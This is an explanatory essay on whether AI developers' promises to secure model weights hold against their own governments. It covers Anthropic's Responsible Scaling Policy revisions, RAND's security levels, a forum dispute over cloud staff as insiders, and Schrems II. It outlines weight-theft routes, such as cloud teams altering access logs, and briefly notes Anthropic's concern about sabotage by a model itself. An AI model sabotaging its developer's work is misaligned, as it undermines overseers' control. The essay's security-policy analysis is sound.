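# Can AI developers' promises to secure model weights hold against the state that governs them?

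## Model weights, security promises and what a state can demand

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and they determine how it turns a question into an answer. The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. The company that trains the model stores the weights as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. AI developers therefore promise to protect the weights of their strongest models from theft and misuse. They mostly have criminals, competitors and foreign spies in mind.

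A government with legal power over a developer does not need to break in. It can order the company to hand something over, or make refusal very expensive, and in 2026 the United States used such power on an AI company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of Claude, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The value of a developer's promise against such a state depends on who can enforce it and what the state wants.

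### Why custody of the file matters

Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best of its time, takes a great deal of money, data and specialised hardware. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and costs have risen since. Someone who obtains the finished weights doesn't have to train the model. By RAND's account, they need only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its parts connect, and computing power to run the model. A skilled person might work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent for about 750 words. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that know-how is harder to obtain all at once, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

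The file is also smaller than one might expect. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, a model of that size, in July 2025, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the download at 958.52 gigabytes. Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, because Moonshot trained it to work with numbers of roughly half a byte each. Either model would fit on one of the largest memory cards on sale, which hold four terabytes.

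RAND says the size of weight files helps defenders, because a company can watch for terabytes leaving its network. But a thief who evades that monitoring leaves the original untouched, and SecurityWeek notes that the owner may never learn of the theft. Neither point matters much when a state has a legal order, because the company's own engineers would make the copy. Developers also can't keep the weights offline. Paying customers expect the model to answer at any hour, so the weights have to sit on running servers, which often belong to someone else.

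### Four kinds of promise

Several developers have published policies that tie stronger security to more capable models, including Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy. RAND describes these frameworks as voluntary, and a company can change its own policy. Staff, investors and journalists may press the company to keep its commitments, but an outsider usually has no legal basis to sue if it doesn't. Microsoft made a promise of this kind to its European customers in 2025, when it said it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A company can keep a promise to challenge such an order, but it can't guarantee that the challenge will succeed.

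A contract with a customer or a cloud provider is firmer, because the other party can sue. A cloud provider may promise a developer not to look at what runs on the servers it rents out, and a developer may promise a hospital to keep its model available. But courts mostly award money for a breach, which cannot undo the copying of a file. A contract may also give the customer no remedy for losing service. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that in June 2026 businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning and had no contractual remedy.

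If a company breaks a commitment to a regulator, the regulator can fine it or refuse it a permit. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI in the United States, shows how far this could go. A regulator would authorise a training run only after verifying the security measures it had agreed with the developer, so breaking the promise would make the whole project illegal. Such a commitment is probably the strongest of the four against thieves, but it may be the weakest against the regulator's own government, because the regulator is part of the state. It is hard to imagine a regulator punishing a company for surrendering its weights to the defence ministry under a valid order.

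In a usage policy, the customer makes the promise. The developer prohibits uses such as mass surveillance and enforces the policy by closing accounts. This works as long as the model runs on machines the developer controls. A customer with its own copy of the weights can ignore the policy, and the developer can then only sue. Suing may achieve little when the customer is a government.

### Why a lawful order normally overrides a contract

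Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only the parties who made it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this idea to a government agency in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002). Waffle House, a restaurant chain, required job applicants to agree to settle any dispute by private arbitration. Eric Baker signed the agreement, was hired, had a seizure at work and soon lost his job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued the company in its own name, and Waffle House argued that the case belonged in arbitration. The Court disagreed because the agency had not signed the agreement, and a contract between Baker and his employer could not take away powers that Congress had given the agency.

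Even a strict contract between a developer and its cloud provider to keep model weights from third parties does not reduce the powers of a government that never signed it. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly about personal data in its 2020 Schrems II judgment.

The gold clause disputes of the 1930s help explain why a developer may break its own security promise when the state orders it to. Privity does not explain this, because the developer is a party to the contract. American railroad bonds commonly promised payment in gold coin or its equivalent, to protect lenders against a falling dollar. Congress annulled such clauses in 1933, and the bondholders lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1935). The Court held that private parties make contracts subject to the government's rightful authority, and that the government owes no compensation when its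 use of that authority defeats a contract.

The word "rightful" leaves room for judicial review. The Court reserved the power to decide whether Congress had acted arbitrarily, and a company can likewise ask a judge whether an order is lawful before obeying it. A developer can therefore promise to contest orders in court, to warn the customer where the law allows it, and perhaps to bear the customer's losses, but it cannot promise that a valid order will have no effect.

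A state is somewhat more constrained when it has signed the contract itself. In Perry v. United States, decided on the same day as Norman, the U.S. Supreme Court clearly distinguished overriding private contracts from repudiating the government's own promises, and it did not let Congress cancel the gold clause in federal bonds. The bondholder still got no extra money, because the Court found that he had suffered no real loss. A developer that sells to a government therefore has a promise from that government, but it is less certain how much the developer could recover in court if the government broke it.

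### Host states

A host state is any state with legal power over the developer, its staff, its cloud provider or the data centre where the weights are stored. One model can have several. Mistral AI is a French developer, described on Microsoft's *Mistral* page as a Paris-based startup. Microsoft, an American company, sells access to Mistral's models through its cloud and has listed a version of Mistral-Large among the models available from its Sweden Central region. France has power over the developer, the United States over the cloud provider, and Sweden over the data centre and its staff. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so nobody would need an order to get those. A developer that kept its weights secret and rented servers the same way would be exposed to the same three governments.

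When several governments have authority over the same model weights, an order from any one of them could be enough to override the developer's security promises. A Swedish court can give orders to the people who run the site, while an American order would go to Microsoft's headquarters and a French one to Mistral, which presumably keeps a master copy. Two governments may also give contradictory orders, and the company then has to choose which law to break. Orders can also depend on nationality. The June 2026 directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those inside the United States.

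### Five things a state may want

"Compelled access" means that a state obtains the weights, or the use or alteration of the model, through a legal order or a threat that the developer cannot safely defy. The threat can be commercial. RUSI observes that a company the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse a request for "voluntary" access. A state may also want to deny other people access. In all, there are five demands to distinguish.

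1. A copy of the weights. The state can then run the model on its own machines, beyond the developer's monitoring and usage rules. The developer cannot undo this, since nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

2. Use of the model on the state's own terms. The weights stay where they are and the state wants the restrictions lifted. The US Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over this, the uses in question being domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

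3. A changed model. The state has the developer remove safeguards, or train in some behaviour that suits it, possibly without telling other users. The FBI wanted something comparable from Apple in 2016, when it sought special software to get into a locked iPhone.

4. A halt or limit on supply. The June 2026 directive belongs here. Two weeks later OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported. The government need not touch the weights at all.

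5. Secret access through staff or hosts. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes extorting an employee, gaining financial or legal leverage over the organisation, and paying its leaders for covert access. RAND's example of access with an organisation's approval is Carnivore, an FBI tool from the late 1990s for monitoring internet traffic with a court's authorisation.

RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND warns that companies in countries whose intelligence services have a record of operating domestically will find their weights significantly harder to secure than the analysis implies. The published estimates are therefore least reliable when the attacker is the host state.

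A promise to protect weights from theft covers copying and secret access. A developer could keep that promise while giving a government unlimited use of its model, or shutting the model down on its orders. Technical protection has similar gaps. Encryption may stop a data centre operator from reading the weights, but it doesn't help a customer whose service has been cut off.

### Is state access a harm?

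People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether it is bad. Some see an abuse of power, or at least conditions that invite one. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported swift opposition to the June restrictions. OpenAI complied but said that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default. RUSI worries about the procedure, in which a small circle of officials decides who may use these models, in the name of national security and on criteria that outsiders cannot see. Labs that negotiate individually, without a common standard to cite, are easy to pressure.

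Others regard state control as ordinary self-defence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues from history that governments have taken authority over every technology with both civilian and military uses that seriously altered state power, and that even privately built telephone networks were eventually required to give governments access. This is fairly persuasive as a forecast but weaker as a justification, since governments may have been wrong to take that authority. American officials had a more immediate reason to act. Anthropic itself had warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that criminals could exploit, and the government would have had to justify doing nothing after hearing this.

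The safety-testing argument for state access is that a regulator cannot judge a product it may not examine. *Certified Safe* cites Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed more than a hundred people in 1937 after its maker had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The following year, Congress required drug firms to submit evidence of safety before selling. Testing an AI model can require deep access. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when British and American government institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models in July 2026, they ran the closed models with system-level safeguards disabled to measure their full capabilities. A government planning to misuse a model would also ask for the safeguards to be disabled, so the demand alone does not show whether it is harmful.

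There is also a democratic argument for government access, because without it a few unelected company executives decide who may use a very powerful technology. RUSI accepts that such access is "neither novel nor necessarily illegitimate" and focuses on its legal basis. The EU's AI Act, which anyone can read, lets the Commission's AI Office request information from developers and evaluate their models. The American framework for early access was still unpublished in October 2026, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish even which models it covered. Someone could therefore consistently trust the European arrangement and distrust the American one. But published powers remain in force after the governments that wrote them leave office, so a person who fears the next government more than the present one has reason to want weights beyond the reach of both.

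## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: what a weight-security promise covers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, is the oldest of the developers' voluntary frameworks. Its history is easy to trace because Anthropic (2026) keeps the old versions online with notes on the changes. By July 2026 there had been nine versions. Anthropic's promise to protect weights from theft changed several times over that period, mostly in which attackers it covered.

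### The attackers on the list

The original 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the British research institute GovAI, recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under ASL-3, attackers without a state behind them should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be unable to do so without significant expense. This promise only makes theft expensive for a government, and a host state with a valid legal order can obtain the weights for little more than legal fees.

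With version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic replaced many specific controls with broader goals and listed which attackers ASL-3 did and did not cover. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept the list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state-sponsored programmes that "specifically target us", for example through a newly devised attack or a compromised insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit software flaws nobody has fixed yet.

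The policy covered a government that sends malicious emails to ten thousand companies in the hope that somebody clicks, but not one that targets Anthropic specifically, as a host state does when it issues an order to the company.

Anthropic based the exclusion on what the models could do. ASL-3 security was meant mainly for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A government with its own weapons programme would gain little from these models, and Anthropic planned further tests to confirm this. Models that could help state programmes would need a higher standard, ASL-4, which Anthropic described as protecting against theft by states but had not yet worked out in detail. The argument is sound for these weapons, but governments also want AI models for surveillance, hacking and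 ordinary military work. A host state is much more likely to want a model for those purposes than for help with a crude bioweapon.

In October 2024 Anthropic also published a plan for ASL-3 security, which it called non-binding. The plan included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, granting temporary rather than standing access, planting fake weight files as bait for intruders, and sweeping the premises for listening devices. Anthropic expected the standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. These measures help as long as someone in the company is prepared to refuse access, but if the company intends to obey a government order to hand over the weights, its staff can approve the access themselves.

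### The insider exclusion

Version 2.2 differs from its predecessor mainly in one footnote. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The promise therefore covered insider risk only from people without such access.

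Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The timing makes it look as though the company narrowed a promise just before it had to keep it, and perhaps it did, but it gave an argument in the changelog. The weapons scenario it feared involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. They would more likely get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on any question, than through theft, so the few employees who could steal the weights add little to that risk. Anthropic's second reason was that, with models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, it feared sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

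The exclusion matters a good deal for a host state. A state-compromised insider is someone who acts for a government out of loyalty, for money or under pressure, and an American engineer who complies with a secret legal demand fits that description fairly well. Anthropic had therefore expressly excluded secret access through staff, one of the five things a state may want, from its promise. The promise had also never covered an order to the company itself to hand over a copy, because that is not theft.

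Elsewhere in version 2.2, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" whenever a model needed more than the basic ASL-2 protections. It also expected to share test details with the government for models it trained but did not release publicly. These arrangements are sensible if the danger is terrorism, but they also let the government know which weights are worth asking for. Version 3.4, from July 2026, no longer contains the promise to notify.

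Under version 2.2, Anthropic would delete model weights if it could not meet the ASL-3 security standard even with interim measures. No government could then copy or commandeer them. But the clause applied only when Anthropic's defences against thieves fell short, and the company thought it would rarely need it. Deleting weights after receiving a government order for them would probably be a crime.

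### RAND's five levels

Later versions of Anthropic's policy use a scale from RAND's 2024 study of weight security. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably stop. It also gave a rough measure of the people, time and money each kind of attacker has.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
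| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

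The ASL-3 standard of May 2025 is a little below SL3 on this scale. RAND's SL3 includes both cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while Anthropic's standard covered the syndicates but excluded the insiders with the most access.

RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it cited this finding as one of the difficulties that had led to the rewrite.

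RAND lists legal cover as a resource of attackers in the top two rows of its scale, meaning that their own government will protect them from prosecution. This protection is different from legal power over the victim, and the scale has no row for attackers with that power.

### Are cloud companies insiders?

Amazon and Google already hosted Claude when Anthropic announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would host it too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded by arguing there that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

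Habryka's argument starts from Anthropic's promise to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams, which made no exception for those of its hosts. Claude is available in many of Amazon's and Google's regions, so the weights presumably sit in ordinary data centres, without the precautions of a high-security government cloud. With a senior executive's approval, a team at one of these companies could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it had chosen. The team would then have practically unlimited physical access to a computer with the weights in its memory, and Habryka thought that a competent team could extract them without much difficulty. Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to prevent this, and by his reading most of them did not have it.

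Habryka thought the theft unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth attempting within a year at about 6 percent. He wanted to know whether Anthropic's policy meant anything, and he did not call the company reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gave the company's first answer. He wrote that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud providers, and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton then added in a brief message that the May 2025 footnote addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, publicly agreed, arguing that the scenario was out of scope because people at a cloud company with access to the weights are insiders. He cited the definition used by CISA, the US cybersecurity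 agency, in support.

Habryka replied that this stretched the word "insiders" beyond recognition. He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with a security background, and they had taken it to mean people who work at Anthropic, perhaps 50 to 100 of them with the relevant access. Karnofsky's reading, he said, might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky doubted this. He had meant people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom he thought worked at Anthropic, and he conceded that he didn't know why the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights". On this narrower reading, though, a data-centre executive without authorised access would not be an insider, and an attack by a team that executive sent would be ordinary corporate espionage, which the policy covered.

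Habryka seems to have the better case on the wording. The footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees" in the list of attackers. A separate clause covers partners' data centres and requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the same criteria there. The facts are harder to judge. One commenter pointed out that Amazon's server design, Nitro, gives Amazon's own operators no access to customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that people with physical access to hardware have a long history of breaking its security. The two sides never settled the question, and only Anthropic and its hosts know which protections were in place.

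Whether cloud staff count as insiders or outsiders makes little difference when a government orders them to hand over the weights. If they are insiders, an Amazon engineer who copies the weights under a secret order is a state-compromised insider, and out of scope. If they are outsiders, the order comes from a state that is specifically targeting Anthropic, which is also out of scope. Either way, Anthropic had promised nothing about such an order. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American companies, and what the law can require of them is a separate subject.

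### Version 3: plans and recommendations

Karnofsky told Habryka that he would press for clearer wording. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the list of attackers. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declines to promise the second part on its own. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

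The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can answer that it changed the policy openly and followed its own procedure. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also elects most of the directors. Both are right, so people can rely on a promise of this kind only until the company changes it through that procedure.

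Anthropic's own plan for weights is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It still uses the ASL labels for its current safeguards, so the 2025 exclusions probably still apply in practice, though they now appear only in the changelog. Its recommendations for the industry are much more ambitious. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to argue that no group, "including those backed by top-tier states", becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security roughly in line with SL4. That looks too low, because the weights of a model that can do AI research would surely be a top priority for a leading state. On RAND's scale, SL4 is enough against such a state's standard operations, but only SL5 is enough against its top-priority ones.

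The recommendations also bring insiders back into scope. Under them, developers should restrain employees and contractors, including the chief executive, so that even people with the highest level of access could not do catastrophic harm. This would help somewhat against a host state, because an order usually reaches a company through a few people at the top, and if no single executive can override the system, others have time to object or resign. But the company as a whole could still decide to comply.

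The phrase "top-tier states" contains no exception for the United States, the host state. But Anthropic bases the security it needs on the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime for the industry, and adds that parties subject to such a regime need not count as threats to each other's weights. A government that runs the regime could easily consider itself covered by that exemption. The harm the policy aims to prevent is also a catastrophe, meaning a threat to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and a government taking the weights for domestic surveillance would not meet that definition.

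Specific security goals have moved into a companion document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Version 3.4 describes these as public goals, expressly not hard commitments. As of October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aimed to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thought its models might be able to automate top-level research as early as the beginning of 2027, so the security work may well finish after the models that need it arrive. In May it had doubted that networks isolated from the internet were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, though without matching physical security, and it expected to run models for use in isolated environments soon. It also said it could not assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

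Some of this work is relevant to host states, if only by accident. Anthropic is building its own data centres, which leaves a government one fewer company to approach about the models that run there. It has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. The check could expose a model that an intruder had secretly altered, but it wouldn't help if Anthropic had made the change itself under government orders, unless outsiders could run it. Anthropic also aims to keep a central record of all its critical AI development, a goal it calls "eyes on everything", partly to catch disloyal insiders, but that record would also be very useful to an investigator with a subpoena.

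Secrecy is a further difficulty. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, but it may redact passages to comply with national security restrictions. Since July it has had to acknowledge each redaction and usually give some reason for it. If a report described a secret demand, readers might therefore see that a passage had been removed, unless the order forbade Anthropic from disclosing even the redaction.

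### Other developers and the European Code

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends controls in line with SL2 for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. As in Anthropic's third version, these levels are meant for the whole industry, on the reasoning that one developer's precautions protect society only if the others match them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is organised around controls, such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits for models of "High" capability. It leaves the choice of which attackers to defend against to the company's own analysis, so it does not specify whether OpenAI means to stop a bribed engineer.

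The European Union has a more demanding text on this point. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers its measures should withstand, including insiders and non-state outside attackers. The measures include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and protection against staff who try to take them. A signatory therefore can't do quite what Anthropic did with its footnote in 2025, at least not without explaining to the EU's AI Office why the remaining protection is enough.

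None of these texts names the developer's own government as an attacker. The Code leaves room for it, because a signatory must also consider any other attackers it expects, but a company would have to be brave to name its home government in a document that regulators read. The omission also has a basis in principle. All four texts are about theft and tampering, which involve unauthorised access, while a government with a valid order has authority of its own, and it is reasonable to leave such orders to the courts. The gap would matter less if developers admitted it, because customers who read that a company protects its weights even against "top-tier states" may assume that this includes the state where the company has its headquarters.

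### What California adds

A company can ignore its own voluntary policy, and California has partly fixed this weakness with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for false statements about whether the company is following its framework. GovAI notes that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

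The published promise has become partly enforceable. Anthropic covers its compliance with SB 53 in separate documents, so California may not be able to enforce every sentence of the RSP. A developer may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. California can punish a company for doing less than it promised, but it doesn't set the level of security, so a company could still comply by promising little.

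SB 53 does not restrain the federal government. Federal law prevails over state law under the US Constitution, and the act gives way where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A transfer ordered by a federal court is also hardly "unauthorised", the term the act uses. If Anthropic promised in its California framework never to let the weights leave its own systems and then received a valid federal order to deliver a copy, it would have to deliver it, and California's attorney general would have no realistic case against the company. SB 53 may, however, make it riskier for a developer to comply quietly with a federal request. A developer that volunteers the weights without an order cannot use federal law as a defence, and it would have to reconcile the transfer with its published framework.

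### Asking the state for help

If RAND is right, a developer that wants to keep out the strongest foreign intelligence services needs its own government's help. A company can check an applicant's references, but it cannot search classified files for contacts with a foreign service. It doesn't know what foreign agencies are planning, and it has little chance of finding a component that one of them tampered with in transit. Its government can do these things and can also arrest people.

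The case for accepting the help is that theft by a foreign state is the greater danger. It can't be undone, and the developer can't hold the thief to account in any court. The host state is at least subject to its own law, and it can already demand the weights. On this view, accepting its help with security gives it little that it couldn't get anyway, while refusing leaves the weights open to everyone else. The argument gets stronger as models become more capable, because thieves have reason to mount larger operations to steal them. A company that refused help and then lost a model that could design weapons would find its refusal hard to defend.

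But the host state does gain something by helping to secure the weights. A legal order takes time, leaves a record, and gives the company something to contest in court. An agency already inside the building doesn't need one. Vetting staff gives it a say in who may handle the weights, testing the defences shows it where they are weak, and supplying guards and monitoring equipment may let it take a copy without anyone at the company knowing. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 made it clear that a government will use commercial pressure on an AI company. If the company depends on the government for security, threatening to withdraw clearances or protection would be another way to apply that pressure.

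One precedent supports both sides. After Chinese hackers broke into Google's systems, *The Washington Post* reported in February 2010 that the company was arranging for the National Security Agency, the main American electronic intelligence service, to help it analyse the attack. In October 2013 the newspaper reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had secretly tapped the links between Google's data centres abroad. Nobody has shown that the agency used the earlier arrangement to tap the links. The episode may equally show that a host state will break in whether or not a company accepts its help. Google responded by encrypting the links, which it could do because it still controlled them.

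Habryka raised a more radical doubt, about whether strong security is desirable at all. If rivals can steal a model after a company has spent $100 billion training it, the company will think twice about spending the money, and the race to build stronger models may slow. Governments worried about a secretly developed model could also use stolen weights to find out whether it threatened them. Habryka called this a terrible substitute for proper inspection, and it is, because the same weak security lets in criminals who will strip out the safeguards. Still, keeping foreign states out regardless of the consequences is not obviously the right goal, particularly if it gives one government tighter control.

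A developer can limit its exposure to the state by choosing which kinds of help it accepts. Warnings about planned attacks, advice on defences and prosecution of thieves don't give the agency access to the developer's facilities or systems. Neither do background checks, provided that the company only receives the results and makes its own decisions. Government guards, government monitoring equipment and storage on a classified network do give the agency access, and RAND's account of SL5 suggests that the strongest protection would involve help of this kind. The developer would then rely on its host state to protect the weights, but would not be protected against the host state itself.

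## The Schrems II judgment: why a contract between companies cannot bind a state

Since 2020, companies that send personal data abroad have had to deal with the receiving state's power over that data. The main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems*, known as Schrems II, decided on 16 July 2020. Facebook was sending its European users' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could demand it. The court accepted that a contract cannot bind a government that never signed it, and set out what companies and regulators must do as a result.

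### The complaint against Facebook

Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian, joined Facebook in 2008. Like every user in the EU, he signed up with the company's Irish subsidiary, which passed some or all of its users' data to servers belonging to the American parent. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's access to data held by large internet companies. Within three weeks Schrems asked the Irish data protection regulator to stop the transfers.

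EU law allows personal data to leave the EU only if it stays protected. The European Commission can declare that a country protects data adequately, and companies may then send data there freely. Without such a declaration, the company sending the data (the exporter) can sign standard contractual clauses with the company receiving it (the importer). The Commission writes these clauses, in which the companies promise to protect the data to European standards.

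The regulator rejected Schrems's complaint because the Commission had declared American protection adequate in 2000. The Court of Justice annulled that declaration in October 2015, and Facebook then explained that it relied largely on the clauses. Schrems reworded his complaint to argue that American law obliged Facebook to make the data available to the NSA and the FBI, so the clauses could not justify sending it. The regulator provisionally agreed, but it thought the fault lay in the clauses themselves, which gave people rights against the two companies and none against the United States. The regulator took the issue to the Irish High Court, which referred it to the Court of Justice. Meanwhile, in July 2016, the Commission issued a new declaration, Privacy Shield, for American companies that signed up to a set of privacy principles.

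### What Section 702 allows

The Irish High Court examined American surveillance law in detail, with the US government taking part. Much of the case concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. The section lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the programmes once a year, but it doesn't check whether the agencies have chosen individual targets properly.

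Under a programme called PRISM, internet companies must give the NSA all communications to and from a "selector", such as an email address. Under another programme, Upstream, the operators of the internet's main cables and switches must let the NSA copy and filter the traffic. The NSA also collects data from undersea cables under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order, and no court reviews this collection.

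A company that receives a Section 702 directive must comply in a way that keeps the surveillance secret. It can ask the special court to set the directive aside, and the statute protects it from lawsuits if it complies.

Section 702 is an unlikely tool for taking an American developer's weights, because its targets are foreigners abroad. A European developer that keeps secret weights in an American company's cloud is more exposed. A foreign company can be a target, and US agencies could argue that the files in its account bear on national defence. No public evidence shows that the agencies have used the law this way.

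### Why Privacy Shield fell

A foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, meaning that it matches in substance but need not copy EU law. The Court of Justice found that American law failed this test in two respects.

One was proportionality. A law that lets the state intrude on people's privacy must itself define how far the intrusion may go, and Section 702 contained no limits on surveillance of foreigners for intelligence purposes. President Obama had ordered the agencies in 2014 to tailor their collection as far as feasible. But the US government conceded to the judges that his directive gave people no rights they could enforce in court. The directive also allowed bulk collection.

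The other was the lack of a remedy. Privacy Shield had created an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle European complaints, who reported to the Secretary of State and had no particular protection against dismissal. Nothing in the Commission's decision indicated that the ombudsperson could give the intelligence services binding orders. The judges held that the ombudsperson was no substitute for an independent court and annulled Privacy Shield without a transition period.

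By the same reasoning, if officials promise an AI developer that they will use a copy of the weights only for certain purposes, the promise offers little protection unless somebody outside the executive can enforce it.

### Why the clauses survived

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the clauses, although it agreed with the Irish regulator that a contract cannot bind the American government and that American law lets that government take too much data. The regulator's argument against the clauses looks strong, because a contract seems to protect nobody under those conditions.

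The Court distinguished the clauses from Privacy Shield, which was a finding about one country and so was wrong if that country's law fell short. The clauses are a standard form for use anywhere, including countries whose agencies stay within proper limits, and the Commission does not have to assess every destination before publishing them. They are valid as long as they contain workable ways to stop a transfer when the importer cannot keep its promises.

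Under the judgment, before sending anything, the exporter must check with the importer's help whether the destination's law allows the importer to honour the contract. If it does not, the exporter must add safeguards beyond the clauses, known as supplementary measures. If no measure is good enough, the exporter must suspend the transfer or end the contract. If the exporter continues anyway, the data protection regulator must stop the transfer. The Irish regulator had doubted how far its power to do this extended, and the Court ruled that the regulator also had a duty to use it.

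A footnote to the clauses allowed an importer to obey legal demands that go no further than is necessary in a democratic society to protect national security, defence or public safety. A judge's warrant for one suspect's messages would normally meet this test. An importer that obeys a broader demand breaches the clauses, even though its own law leaves it no choice. The AI developers' security frameworks contain no comparable test, because they deal only with unauthorised access. A developer could adopt one and say publicly which orders it would treat as legitimate and which as a breach of its promise to customers.

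One objection to the judgment is that it asks too much of companies. The Commission misjudged American law twice, despite its large staff and direct contact with American officials, and a small firm that wants to use an American email service now has to assess the same law on its own. The answer is that the firm has chosen to send other people's data abroad, and that a regulator can step in if it gets the assessment wrong. That answer is weaker in practice, since the Irish regulator did not order Facebook's parent, Meta, to stop its transfers until May 2023, when it also fined the company.

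### What a contract can still do

The European Commission rewrote the clauses after the judgment, and the current version is in its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). Clause 14 covers the law of the destination country, and Clause 15 covers government demands for data. In the same month as the decision, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published recommendations with further promises that companies could add to their contracts. The regulators warned that these promises will often need to be combined with technical measures such as encryption. A government order to keep quiet also weakens some of the promises more than others.

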